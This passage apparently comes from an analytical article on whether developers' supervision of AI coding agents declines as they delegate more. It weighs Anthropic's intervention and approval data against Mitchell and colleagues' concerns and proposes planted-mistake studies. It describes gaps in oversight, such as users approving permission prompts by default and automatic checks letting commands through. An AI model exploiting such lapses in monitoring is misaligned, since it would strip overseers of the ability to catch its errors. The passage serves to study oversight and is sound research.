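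The same interviews also partly support Anthropic's view. Developers set limits before the agent started, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. A developer who carefully restricts what the agent can reach may have little reason to interrupt or reject anything, and would then look inattentive in a log of interruptions and approvals.

Developers also report a mix of close and lax supervision. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 69.2 per cent said they interrupted or redirected agents, and 76.6 per cent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 20.6 per cent approved them by default. The same person could do both, since someone who ignores most prompts can still check the finished code. People may also overstate how careful they are.

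Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns pages to read, whereas an agent acts while its user is still trying to follow the plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses. These are reasons adapting may be harder, but they don't show that people will fail to adapt.

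Anthropic's June analysis offers some evidence that users' knowledge helps. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15 per cent of those with expert users still ended in verified success, compared with 4 per cent of those with novices. Experts also set off more actions per prompt, so delegating more did not go with worse results. But Claude rated expertise partly by what users asked it to verify and whether they corrected it, so well-supervised sessions were more likely to count as expert. Anthropic also did not test whether months of delegation reduce expertise.

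Both sides doubt that approving every action is good supervision. Anthropic opposes rules that would require such approval, and Mitchell and colleagues propose reviewing related changes together, taking breaks and regularly working without AI. They disagree over whether people can still supervise once they stop approving actions. The August test can't settle this, because it examined people reading prompts, not whether someone using the auto setting would notice the 116 commands that the check allowed.

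The experienced users in Anthropic's February data had usually spent time approving actions before they let the agent run freely. Under the new default, new users begin with automatic checks, so they may never see the individual commands from which earlier users learned what the agent tends to get wrong.

### Data that could settle it

The number of interventions alone can't show which of the two accounts is right, because it depends on both how many mistakes the agent makes and what share of them the user catches. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in a user's first month and the user catches 40. Six months later, it makes 50 in a month. If the user catches 20, interventions have halved, but the user still catches 40% of mistakes. If the user catches 10, that share has fallen to 20%, so supervision is half as effective.

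Anthropic's own figures have this ambiguity. Among its staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. The agent needed less help, but these figures do not show what share of its remaining mistakes people noticed. Users rejected 7 per cent of prompts according to Anthropic's earlier article, and 3 per cent in August. If the company counted rejections the same way both times, either better commands or less attention could explain the fall.

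The open-source logs are hard to interpret for the same reason. Users kept 65 per cent of the agent's code when it wrote almost everything and 56 per cent when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent may have written better code in the first case, or that people may have checked it less closely. The second explanation is more worrying because commits in which the agent wrote almost everything introduced about 3.8 times as many security flaws per line as commits that people wrote alone. But people may also have chosen different kinds of projects for each way of working.

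Mitchell and colleagues suggest several more informative measures. The table adapts them to the dispute and lists predictions for the same users as they gain experience.

| Measure | If people monitor actively | If oversight erodes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted mistakes that they catch | Steady or rising | Falling |
| Time spent reviewing complex work | Longer than for simple work | About the same as for simple work |
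| Requests for more evidence when stakes rise | More | No more than usual |

Planted mistakes are the most direct test of supervision because the researchers know the right answer. Anthropic planted one per tester in a single session. A better study would plant harmless mistakes in regular users' own projects over several months and randomly assign people to manual approval, plan approval or automatic checks. It would count the mistakes people caught at any point, including in later review, and the harmless work they rejected. Testing the same people without the agent at the start and end would show whether they had lost skill, and asking them about the finished code would show whether they understood it.

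In such a study, timing how long employees take to review an agent's work would be a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Employees who know that their employer is timing them may leave a window open without reading it. Catching planted mistakes is harder to fake, but planting too many would teach users to expect them.
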